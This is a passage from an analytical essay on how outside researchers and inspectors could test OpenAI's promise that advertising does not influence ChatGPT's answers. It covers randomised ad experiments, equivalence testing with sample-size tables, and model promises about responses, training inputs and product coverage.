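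Someone who had asked ChatGPT the same questions every week in Chicago and Berlin since January could check whether the American answers changed in February while the German ones did not. A new model released in both countries at once would affect both sets of answers, so it would not distort the comparison. But the comparison could not detect influence through training, because a model trained on American ad clicks would also answer questions in Berlin. The opportunity has mostly passed, since ads now run in 89 countries and nobody can go back to collect the earlier answers.

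In *Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper still under review, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze used the rollout to study visits to online shops rather than chatbot answers. They counted how many people came from ChatGPT to 1,898 shops without clicking an ad, in data covering nearly 10 billion visits over 60 weeks.

For each shop, country and type of device, Kaiser and Schulze compared unpaid visits from ChatGPT with unpaid visits from Google search. They then compared the change in countries that had ads with the change in the European Union, which had none until two days after the data ended. Suppose that a shop's visits from ChatGPT grow by 30% relative to its visits from Google in the United States, and by 38% in the EU. Since 1.30 divided by 1.38 is 0.94, the estimated effect is about 6% fewer visits from ChatGPT than the European trend would predict, even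 though American visits from ChatGPT have grown relative to those from Google.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* reports an estimate of −5.9% for the first 13 weeks, with a range from −12.6% to +1.2%, which includes zero. People took up ChatGPT faster in North America than in Europe, and adjusting for this gives estimates from −7.2% to −8.4%, with ranges that exclude zero. Kaiser and Schulze summarise the effect as a fall of roughly 6% to 8%.

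The method works only if visits in the two regions would have followed the same trend without ads. A combined test found no clear difference in trends before the launches, but four of the five groups of countries failed the test individually. The combined test also wrongly found a difference in 49 of 100 simulated rollouts without ads, when about five would be expected if the threshold was the usual 5%. The four failures may therefore be weak evidence that the trends differed, but so many false positives also suggest that visits fluctuate in ways the method doesn't capture. If those fluctuations affect the main estimate, its uncertainty range should be wider than the published one.

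Even if the fall is real and ads caused it, ChatGPT's answers may not have changed. Some users may click an ad instead of a link in the answer, replacing an unpaid visit with a paid one, perhaps to a different shop. Others may dislike the ads and ask ChatGPT fewer questions, or switch to another chatbot. Users who choose Ads-Free get fewer messages, so they have fewer chances to visit a shop.

Other explanations don't involve ads. If OpenAI introduced shopping features in the United States before Europe, more Americans might have compared products without leaving ChatGPT. And because the study measures visits from ChatGPT against visits from Google, a change to Google's search results in one region could look like a fall in visits from ChatGPT.

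OpenAI would have broken its promise only if ads caused the model to give fewer links or less useful recommendations. The visitors who still came were about as likely to buy as before, with the share who bought changing by only 0.02 percentage points from 2.21%. We would expect this if ChatGPT gave fewer links of the same quality, but also if its answers stayed the same and fewer people asked for them.

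Knowing users' plans would help separate these explanations. Subscribers to Plus see no ads, so if their visits fell as much as those of free users, the ads on the screen could not be the reason. The data does not include users' plans, their prompts or records of which ads they saw.

The study also could not have detected the influence that people worry about most. If ChatGPT sends a user to an advertiser instead of its rival, the total number of shop visits stays the same, so even a precise estimate of zero would not have been evidence that ChatGPT treats advertisers and other shops alike. Schulze's conclusions, quoted in PRLeap's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), instead concern whether OpenAI can make its ads more profitable without making ChatGPT less valuable to users.

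### Buying ads for a random half of products

To test whether being an advertiser affects ChatGPT's answers, a researcher has to control which brands advertise. Suppose 200 small shoe brands that have never advertised in ChatGPT agree to take part, and the researcher buys ads for 100 of them, chosen at random. The researcher then asks about shoes in Temporary Chats, where no ads appear, and counts how often the model mentions each brand. The questions have to be specific, such as a request for waterproof trail shoes with a wide fit, or the model will name only famous brands.

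This is the cleanest test available to an outsider. Chance alone decides which brands advertise, so the advertisers are not systematically better known than the other brands, as they usually would be. The model, the accounts, the questions and the dates are the same for both groups, because a single answer can include brands from either. Keeping ads out of the conversations separates the effect of being an advertiser from the effect of an ad on the screen.

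The researcher has to guard against ads changing the answers indirectly. A product feed uploaded for ads may also enter the unpaid results, so all 200 brands should submit equally complete feeds. The test should also be short. If it ran for a year, the ads might bring in customers who wrote reviews that ChatGPT's search might find.

Outsiders have bought ads as a test before. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021), volunteers posted 477 software-generated ads to find out how Google and Facebook enforced their political advertising policies during the 2018 US election. The researchers found systematic errors, though the number of volunteers limited the size of the study.

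The ads don't have to cost much. The largest ChatGPT ad account with publicly known prices paid $1.72 a click, according to Search Engine Journal. At that price, 100 clicks for each of 100 brands would cost about $17,000.

Advertisers can't see the prompts behind their ads. They can supply hints about where an ad might fit, but OpenAI's guide, quoted by Search Engine Journal, says these "do not guarantee" that it will appear in particular conversations. This is a serious obstacle to placing B's ad in a chosen conversation and studying the next answer. It matters much less for testing the effect of advertiser status, because the researcher asks the questions separately and OpenAI's totals are enough to confirm that each campaign ran.

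The number of brands is a bigger constraint. 3,800 answers per group are enough only if the answers are independent, but 38 answers about one brand contain less information than 38 answers about different brands. If lasting differences between brands account for 5% of the variation in mentions, the researcher would need about 290 brands in each group instead of 100, with 38 answers per brand. Asking more questions can't make up for having too few brands. With only 20 brands in each group, even a million answers would provide only about as much information as 400 independent ones. Measuring how often the model mentions each brand before the ads begin, and then comparing the changes, helps more.

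The brands in the test also compete with each other. Suppose ten shoes each have a 10% chance of being the model's top recommendation, and five start to advertise. If advertising raises each of their chances to 12%, the other five must fall to an average of 8%. The gap between the groups is four points, although each advertiser has gained only two. The permutation test would still detect that advertising matters, but the researcher should not report the gap as the benefit to an advertiser.

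This experiment would miss any favour that a small test budget can't buy. If OpenAI gave an advantage only to companies that had spent millions of dollars, or that had advertised for years, 100 small brands spending less than $200 each would never receive it. It also doesn't measure the effect of an ad within a conversation or of deals other than ads. Results for shoe brands can't show how ChatGPT treats hotels.

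### A check on Yelp

Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses, has faced a similar suspicion for years. It sells ads to those businesses, and its software filters out reviews that seem suspicious. Business owners have accused the company of using this filter to reward those who advertise and punish those who don't.

In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), a study of review fraud among restaurants in the Boston area, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found no evidence that Yelp's filter treated advertisers' reviews differently. They could compare the reviews the software removed with those it left in place because Yelp kept the filtered reviews on a separate page that anyone could read. ChatGPT's users have no such page listing the products that the software retrieved but the model did not mention.

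A check of this kind has the usual weakness that restaurants choose whether to advertise. If those that advertise also post more fake reviews, a fair filter would remove a larger share of their reviews, and a filter that removed the same share from everyone would favour advertisers. Assigning ads at random would avoid this problem. Even if the filter is fair, ads could still influence other things, such as the order in which restaurants appear in search results.

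### How far outsiders can get

Outsiders can refute a promise that ads do not influence individual responses. They can test the effect of ads by comparing Temporary Chats with ordinary ones, and the effect of being an advertiser by buying ads at random.

OpenAI might object that such tests don't represent real use, which is a much better objection to a test that finds no effect than to one that finds an effect. Someone who sends the same 25 messages from hundreds of new accounts doesn't behave like a person shopping for shoes, and Tschantz and colleagues point out that a company could respond differently to users it suspects of probing its system. But if the model mentions brands more often when a coin toss has made them advertisers, then advertiser status affects at least some answers, even if it affects ordinary users less. A company that recognised the test accounts would have reason to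 remove the influence from their answers, so it would be strange if only those accounts showed it.

Outsiders are more seriously limited by what they can detect. They would probably find an advantage for all advertisers that raised mentions from 10% to 15%, but would probably miss one that applied to 2% of users or to a few very large advertisers. Outsiders could still refute the promise, but OpenAI can't treat their failure to do so as strong evidence that the promise is true.

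Outsiders can only partly test for coverage influence. Product feeds are the most promising case, because shops can choose whether to send one. If a random half of 200 shops without feeds began submitting feeds, the researcher could measure how much a feed increased mentions. To separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of better data, every shop would have to publish on its own website the information its feed would contain.

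Nobody outside OpenAI can assign content licences at random, but many deals have public dates. A researcher could check whether ChatGPT cites a publisher more often after the publisher signs a deal, and whether other chatbots also cite it more often. This comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment because publishers choose when to sign and may give OpenAI's crawlers access on the same day.

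Outsiders could refute a promise that partnerships do not influence product results, like the one OpenAI removed from its shopping page, by showing that a randomly assigned partnership makes a product appear more often. They would not have to locate the step at which the partner gained its advantage. They could not measure coverage influence exactly as we defined it, because they never see the candidate set and so can't tell whether a missing shoe failed to enter it or the model received the shoe and left it out.

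Secret deals are harder to test, because a researcher has to know who the partners are to compare them with other companies. Outsiders also can't measure the combined effect of all of OpenAI's deals, because they have no access to a version of ChatGPT without them. So they can refute claims about particular relationships that are public or that they can create themselves, but not the general claim that OpenAI's commercial relationships have no effect on coverage.

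Outsiders would find it almost impossible to establish that advertising influenced a model through training. They would need to compare the released model with one trained without signals shaped by advertising, and OpenAI has no reason to release that second model. The previous release is a poor substitute because so much else changes between releases. A model from a company without ads is also a poor substitute, since models from different companies favour different brands for many reasons.

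In principle, randomly assigning ads makes some tests possible even without a second model to compare against. Within a single model, the 100 brands that didn't advertise can serve as a control group for the 100 that did. If OpenAI trains its next model on ad clicks, the advertised brands should gain on the others, and the researcher could look for this by repeating the questions after the release.

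In practice, the effect would probably be too small to detect. The test described above would buy about 10,000 clicks, spread over 100 small brands, and these would have little influence on training that draws on the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people. If the advertised brands did gain, it might be because the ads led people to write about them online and that writing entered the training data. The test would also miss a general tilt towards recommending shopping, because the tilt would apply to both groups of brands.

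Outsiders could also learn about training from leaks or lawsuits. A former employee might publish a memo showing that OpenAI chose which model to launch based on ad revenue, or a court might order the company to produce records of its reward signals. One such document could reveal more about training than a very large set of test questions could, which is the best reason to think the verdict on training is too pessimistic.

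Records proving that OpenAI had rewarded its model for ad clicks would refute a promise not to train on ad clicks, but they would not by themselves refute the promise that ads do not influence answers. The records would not show how much the answers changed as a result, so OpenAI could reply that the reward was too small to matter. Only OpenAI could settle that, by training the model again without the reward.

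Outsiders also can't count on internal documents becoming public. A leak requires an employee who knows about the practice and is willing to take the risk, and a lawsuit has to get far enough for a court to order disclosure. If nobody at the company has noticed a bias, no internal document will describe it.

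## How to write a promise that could fail a test

Outsiders can test only part of what OpenAI promises, but OpenAI could word its promises so that more results would count against them. Any causal claim must specify a treatment, an outcome, a population and the conditions held fixed. A testable promise must also specify the period it covers, the largest effect it allows and the evidence that would refute it.

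No company has made the three model promises below. They are new constructions, one for each kind of influence, with OpenAI as the example.

### Why a promise needs a tolerance

Suppose a researcher collects 15,400 answers with brand B's ad and 15,400 without it, and the model names B in exactly 10% of each group. The true effect could still be about half a percentage point in either direction. More answers would narrow this range but never reduce it to zero, so even a company that kept a promise of zero influence could not prove it.

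Setting a *tolerance*, the largest effect that a promise of no influence allows, solves this problem. It also keeps trivial effects from breaking the promise, such as a slight change in which brands the model names when a server is busy.

One percentage point is a reasonable tolerance for a brand that the model names in 10% of answers. Drug ads shifted models' choices by far more, 12.6 points, when the models could see the ads. But for a brand named in 1% of answers, a rise of one point would double its mentions, so a tolerance of one-tenth of the brand's usual rate suits small brands better.

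### Reversing the burden of proof

In an ordinary test, ads are presumed to have no effect until the data show otherwise, so a company can benefit from testing badly. With only 500 answers in each group, a test would miss a rise from 10% to 12% more than four times out of five, and the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company needs data to reject it. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out that ads lower B's rate by a point or more, and the other to rule out that they raise it by a point or more. The company passes only if both possibilities are ruled out. If each test has a 5% risk of error, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect to lie between −1 and +1 points.

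With 500 answers in each group, the interval is about six points wide, so the company cannot pass whatever the answers are. If p is the brand's usual rate, d is the tolerance and the true effect is zero, the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 1.645 sets the 5% risk of error in each test. The 1.28 gives the company an 80% chance of passing, with the 20% chance of failing split equally between the two tests. For a 10% rate and a tolerance of one point, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.18 / 0.0001, or about 15,400 answers in each group.

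| Brand's usual rate | Tolerance | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1 point | 15,400 |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 1.54 million |
| 50% | 1 point | 42,800 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 169,000 |

If ads really raised B's rate by half a point, the company would still be keeping its promise, but it would need about 45,500 answers in each group to have the same chance of passing the test. A company therefore has a reason to keep the true effect well below the tolerance.

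A test with 15,400 answers in each group can end in three ways.

| Observed change in B's rate | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 points | −0.4 to +0.8 | The company kept its promise |
| +0.7 points | +0.1 to +1.3 | Undecided |
| +1.8 points | +1.2 to +2.4 | The company broke its promise |

In the undecided case, an ordinary test would barely detect an effect. That effect could be smaller or larger than the tolerance, and the only way to find out is to collect more chatbot answers.

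A test of one brand needs 30,800 answers in total. SE Ranking collected more than that in a single day in July, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

### A promise about single responses

The first model promise covers both the ad in a conversation and the brand's status as an advertiser.

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, showing a brand's ad earlier in a conversation, or listing the brand as an advertiser in our records, will change the rate at which ChatGPT's answers name that brand by less than one percentage point. If fewer than 10% of answers usually name the brand, the limit is one-tenth of its usual rate. The limit applies to the average over any set of 100 or more shopping questions about the brand's type of product, and to any group of logged-in users on the Free and Go plans, provided the tester chooses both before the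 test. Replacing our full list of advertisers with an empty list will also change the share of answers that first recommend a product from any company on the full list by less than one percentage point. In each comparison, the model version, the conversation so far and the contents of the product database stay the same, but our hidden instructions and search rankings may differ. We exclude replies from Sponsored Agents and conversations in which the user has shared an ad with ChatGPT. We will claim to have kept this promise only if we publish an equivalence test for each new model version and pass it. We have broken the promise if the whole 90% confidence interval falls outside the limit in each of two randomised tests that use different conversations.

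The choice of questions matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about running shoes, and advertising raises B's rate in those conversations from 10% to 60%. Across all conversations, B's rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A promise about "ChatGPT's answers" in general would allow this, so the model promise covers only questions about the brand's type of product.

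Letting the tester choose the questions and the users makes it harder for effects to cancel out unnoticed. It also stops the company from preparing its model for questions it knows in advance. Requiring two tests makes the company less likely to fail by chance. If the true effect is exactly at the upper limit, one test has a 5% chance of producing an interval entirely above that limit, but two independent tests have only a 0.25% chance of both doing so.

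OpenAI could run these tests much more easily than an outsider. It could switch B's advertiser status on and off in a test copy of its system and compare B's rates under the two settings. Testing 300 randomly chosen brands, each with a usual rate of 10%, would take about 9.2 million answers. Datta told AdExchanger in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute". At two million a minute, the tests would equal less than five minutes of normal traffic.

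Even if advertiser status had no effect, each brand would have an 80% chance of passing its test, so about 60 of the 300 brands would not pass. OpenAI would have to test those brands again with more answers before claiming success.

### A promise about training inputs

A similar test of training would compare models instead of answers. Suppose B's share of recommendations varies by chance between training runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of two points. To show that ad clicks changed the share by less than one point, the company would have to train about 69 models with the clicks and 69 without them, which no company would do with a large model.

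The alternative is to promise something about what goes into training.

> No ad click, ad revenue or other ad-derived metric will enter any reward, dataset or launch decision for a model that we release between 1 January and 31 December 2027 and use to write ChatGPT's answers or rank the search results behind them. This includes training and launch decisions that we made before 2027, and work that other companies do for us. An ad-derived metric is any record that our ad system produces, such as an impression, a click, a price or a conversion, from any user or country, and any score or forecast calculated from such records. Testing this promise requires no comparison with another model, so no other factors have to be held constant. The tolerance is zero, so one reward calculation, training dataset or launch document that uses an ad-derived metric shows that we have broken this promise.

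This is an *input promise*. It covers what the company uses, but not how much the answers would have changed if the company had used something else. A leaked memo showing what the company used could therefore be enough to refute it.

The definition has to cover scores calculated from ad metrics, because a company could otherwise turn clicks into a "quality score" and train on that. The metrics to exclude are easy to list, since OpenAI's help page for advertisers gives the figures that OpenAI reports to them: impressions, clicks, spend, click-through rate, average prices and conversions.

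The ban on using revenue in launch decisions would be the hardest part of the promise to keep. A company needs to know what a new model will cost and earn, and an executive who has seen the revenue forecast cannot forget it. OpenAI could let one group choose the model on quality, safety and running costs, and show the ad revenue forecasts only to people who have no say in the choice.

### Checking the inputs

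Checking an input promise requires access to the company's records. The most basic are *data lineage* records, which show where each dataset came from and how the company changed it. An inspector could start with the reward for an answer and trace each calculation back to the original ratings or clicks. This would expose a disguised quality score if the records are complete.

The inspector could check for gaps in the records by adding a few thousand invented clicks with unusual codes to the ad database and later searching the training data for those codes. The codes would disappear if someone averaged the clicks before they reached the training data, so the inspector would also have to check where the averages went.

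Launch decisions need different evidence, because a dataset does not show why an executive preferred one model to another. Before each A/B test, the company could write down its launch criteria and the figures that decision-makers will see. OpenAI's advertising principles "still shape every product decision", according to AdExchanger's account of remarks by Benji Shomair. With a written record, an inspector could test this claim for a particular launch, for instance by checking whether ad revenue was among the figures presented.

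If the records suggest that a suspicious signal entered training, the company can perform an *ablation run*, which repeats the training without that signal. A few runs could reveal a large effect, but they could not show that an effect is within a one-point tolerance. With a standard deviation of two points between runs, three runs with the signal and three without would probably detect a ten-point rise in B's share. A smaller model would cost less to train but might respond to the signal differently.

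All of this evidence comes from the company, which could give the inspector false records. Cryptography makes that harder. Before training, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of its data and code, a short string that would change if anyone altered either. During training, it saves the model's weights at regular intervals. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training for each and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones. If the company secretly used other data in 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 50 would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of the affected intervals.

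The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the match is only approximate and a very small change to the data could go undetected. The company can avoid showing its data to anyone by using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing what went into it. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so repeating random intervals of the training is more realistic for a large model.

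Neither method can replace the inspector. Even a perfect proof that the company trained its model on a column called "quality score" doesn't show whether someone calculated that score from ad clicks or why the company launched the model.

### A promise about coverage

Some business deals give ChatGPT information that it would otherwise lack, so a promise about coverage cannot sensibly rule out every effect of such deals. Under the third model promise, the information may affect coverage, but the deal itself may not.

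> Suppose we removed every ad account, checkout agreement, product-feed agreement, app agreement and content licence from our records at once. Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, this would change the share of relevant questions for which any product or source enters ChatGPT's candidate set by less than one percentage point. If that share is usually below 10%, the limit is one-tenth of it. This promise covers product and news questions from all users, and the comparison keeps the model version, the questions and our information about each product or source the same. A company without an agreement may send us the same product information as a partner, and we will process it equally fast and carefully. The promise does not cover the effect of having text that we can use only because of a licence, and we will publish a list of those licences. We have broken this promise if we treated equal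 information unequally, or if an independent inspector repeats searches with and without our partnership records and finds, in two separate samples, that the whole 90% confidence interval for a product or source lies outside the limit.

Removing all the deals at once means the promise also protects companies without deals. The inspector can test it without any chatbot answers. OpenAI could run 10,000 past questions through its search software twice, once with its partnership records and once without them, and compare the candidate sets. If only ten questions produced different sets, no product's share could have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points in that sample. This works best if the software always returns the same results for the same search. Otherwise, the inspector has to repeat each search to separate the effect of the deals from chance.

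The comparison would miss an advantage already in the product data, such as corrections that OpenAI's staff made only for partners. To detect such an advantage, the inspector could submit identical feeds from two shops, one with a partnership and one without, and check whether OpenAI processes them the same way.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has published several assurances and a description of its architecture. Osmundson reports that, in this architecture, the choice of ad does not feed back into the answer. This design is a reason to expect OpenAI to pass a test of individual responses, but describing it does not measure the answers.

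Asad Awan came closer to a promise about training when he told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios. This statement could cover the model's weights as well as individual answers. But he didn't define the "core" model, which might exclude the search software, and he didn't say whether the statement applies to launch decisions.

Sam Altman's version is easier to refute in one respect. "We will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you," he wrote on X, as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. This is close to an input promise, because a single contract to sell a recommendation would break it, even if the model would have recommended the product anyway. The promise does not cover influence that nobody pays for, such as a bias the model learns from clicks.

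The closest thing to a published test result is an update from 26 March, six weeks after the ads began. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", that users dismissed few ads, and that the ads had become more relevant. It did not define the metrics, give their values or say how large a change it could have detected. "No impact" could mean that trust hardly moved, or that the measurements were too imprecise to show a fall.

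A more basic problem is that users' trust may not reflect whether the answers changed. If they did not notice a small bias, their trust would stay the same. Trust can also change in reaction to the ads themselves, even if the answers stay the same. For example, in an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*.

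Averaging could also have hidden a fall in trust. An OpenAI spokesperson told eMarketer that fewer than 20% of users saw ads on a given day (*OpenAI's ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*). If trust fell by five points only among those users, an average over all users would fall by less than one point. Six weeks was also probably too short for ad data to affect the training of a new model and for users to react to that model.

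### Would precise promises make things worse?

A lawyer could object that precise promises invite loopholes. If OpenAI promised only that ads would not change how often the model names a brand, the model could name B just as often but praise it more. OpenAI could also send more shopping questions to Sponsored Agents, whose replies the first model promise excludes. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* explains that the brand chooses the information such an agent uses for its answers.

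This is a good reason for OpenAI to keep its general promise and add the precise promises as a minimum. If it found a loophole in the precise ones, it would still have to defend its conduct under the plain meaning of "Ads do not influence the answers". It could also add other outcomes, such as how favourably the model describes a brand, once testers agree on a reliable way to score them.

Vague promises have not reliably protected users. According to Digiday, Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, before an app harvested data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica. The FTC did not impose its $5 billion penalty until 2019. If a promise required a test of every new model, those tests could expose a problem much sooner.

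Small effects can also add up. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). If 1% of them each ask one question about running shoes, and advertising raises B's rate by 0.9 points, the model names B in 108,000 more answers every week without breaking a one-point limit. Ten advertisers could each gain 0.9 points at the expense of smaller companies, so the first model promise also limits the combined share of all advertisers.

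The worry is justified, and the best response is to hold OpenAI to a stricter tolerance than outside testers. A limit of 0.1 points would keep the weekly total in this example below 12,000. Testing it would take about 3.1 million answers per brand, which is too many for most outsiders but fewer than ChatGPT gives in two minutes. Even then, the tolerance should describe what a test can establish and should not permit the company to favour advertisers up to that limit. OpenAI could separately promise never to favour advertisers on purpose, by any amount.

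A more serious weakness of input promises is that they miss indirect routes. OpenAI could keep every ad-derived metric out of training and still give more weight to return visits because each visit now earns ad revenue. A company could train its model to keep people on the platform longer in order to show them more ads. Awan told AdExchanger that OpenAI is not using ads to keep people longer, but that does not address this concern.

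OpenAI can easily close part of this gap. If ads change how users rate answers, it can train only on ratings from accounts that do not show ads. It is harder to exclude a change in how much the company values return visits, because people hold that value before anyone writes it into a formula. The company could publish the weight it gives each type of signal and explain every increase, so that an inspector could at least question them. It could also measure whether each new model suggests more purchases than the last one, although a rise would not show that ads caused it.

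Finally, disclosure could help people manipulate ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI published exactly how it ranks products, sellers would write pages to suit the formula, and the answers would get worse. But the model promises only list metrics that OpenAI does not use, which gives sellers nothing to exploit. Detailed test results are riskier, because they could show a brand which questions lead ChatGPT to name it. OpenAI could publish the number of brands tested, the size of each group and the largest effect found. It could let the inspector see the questions and the brands' names in confidence.
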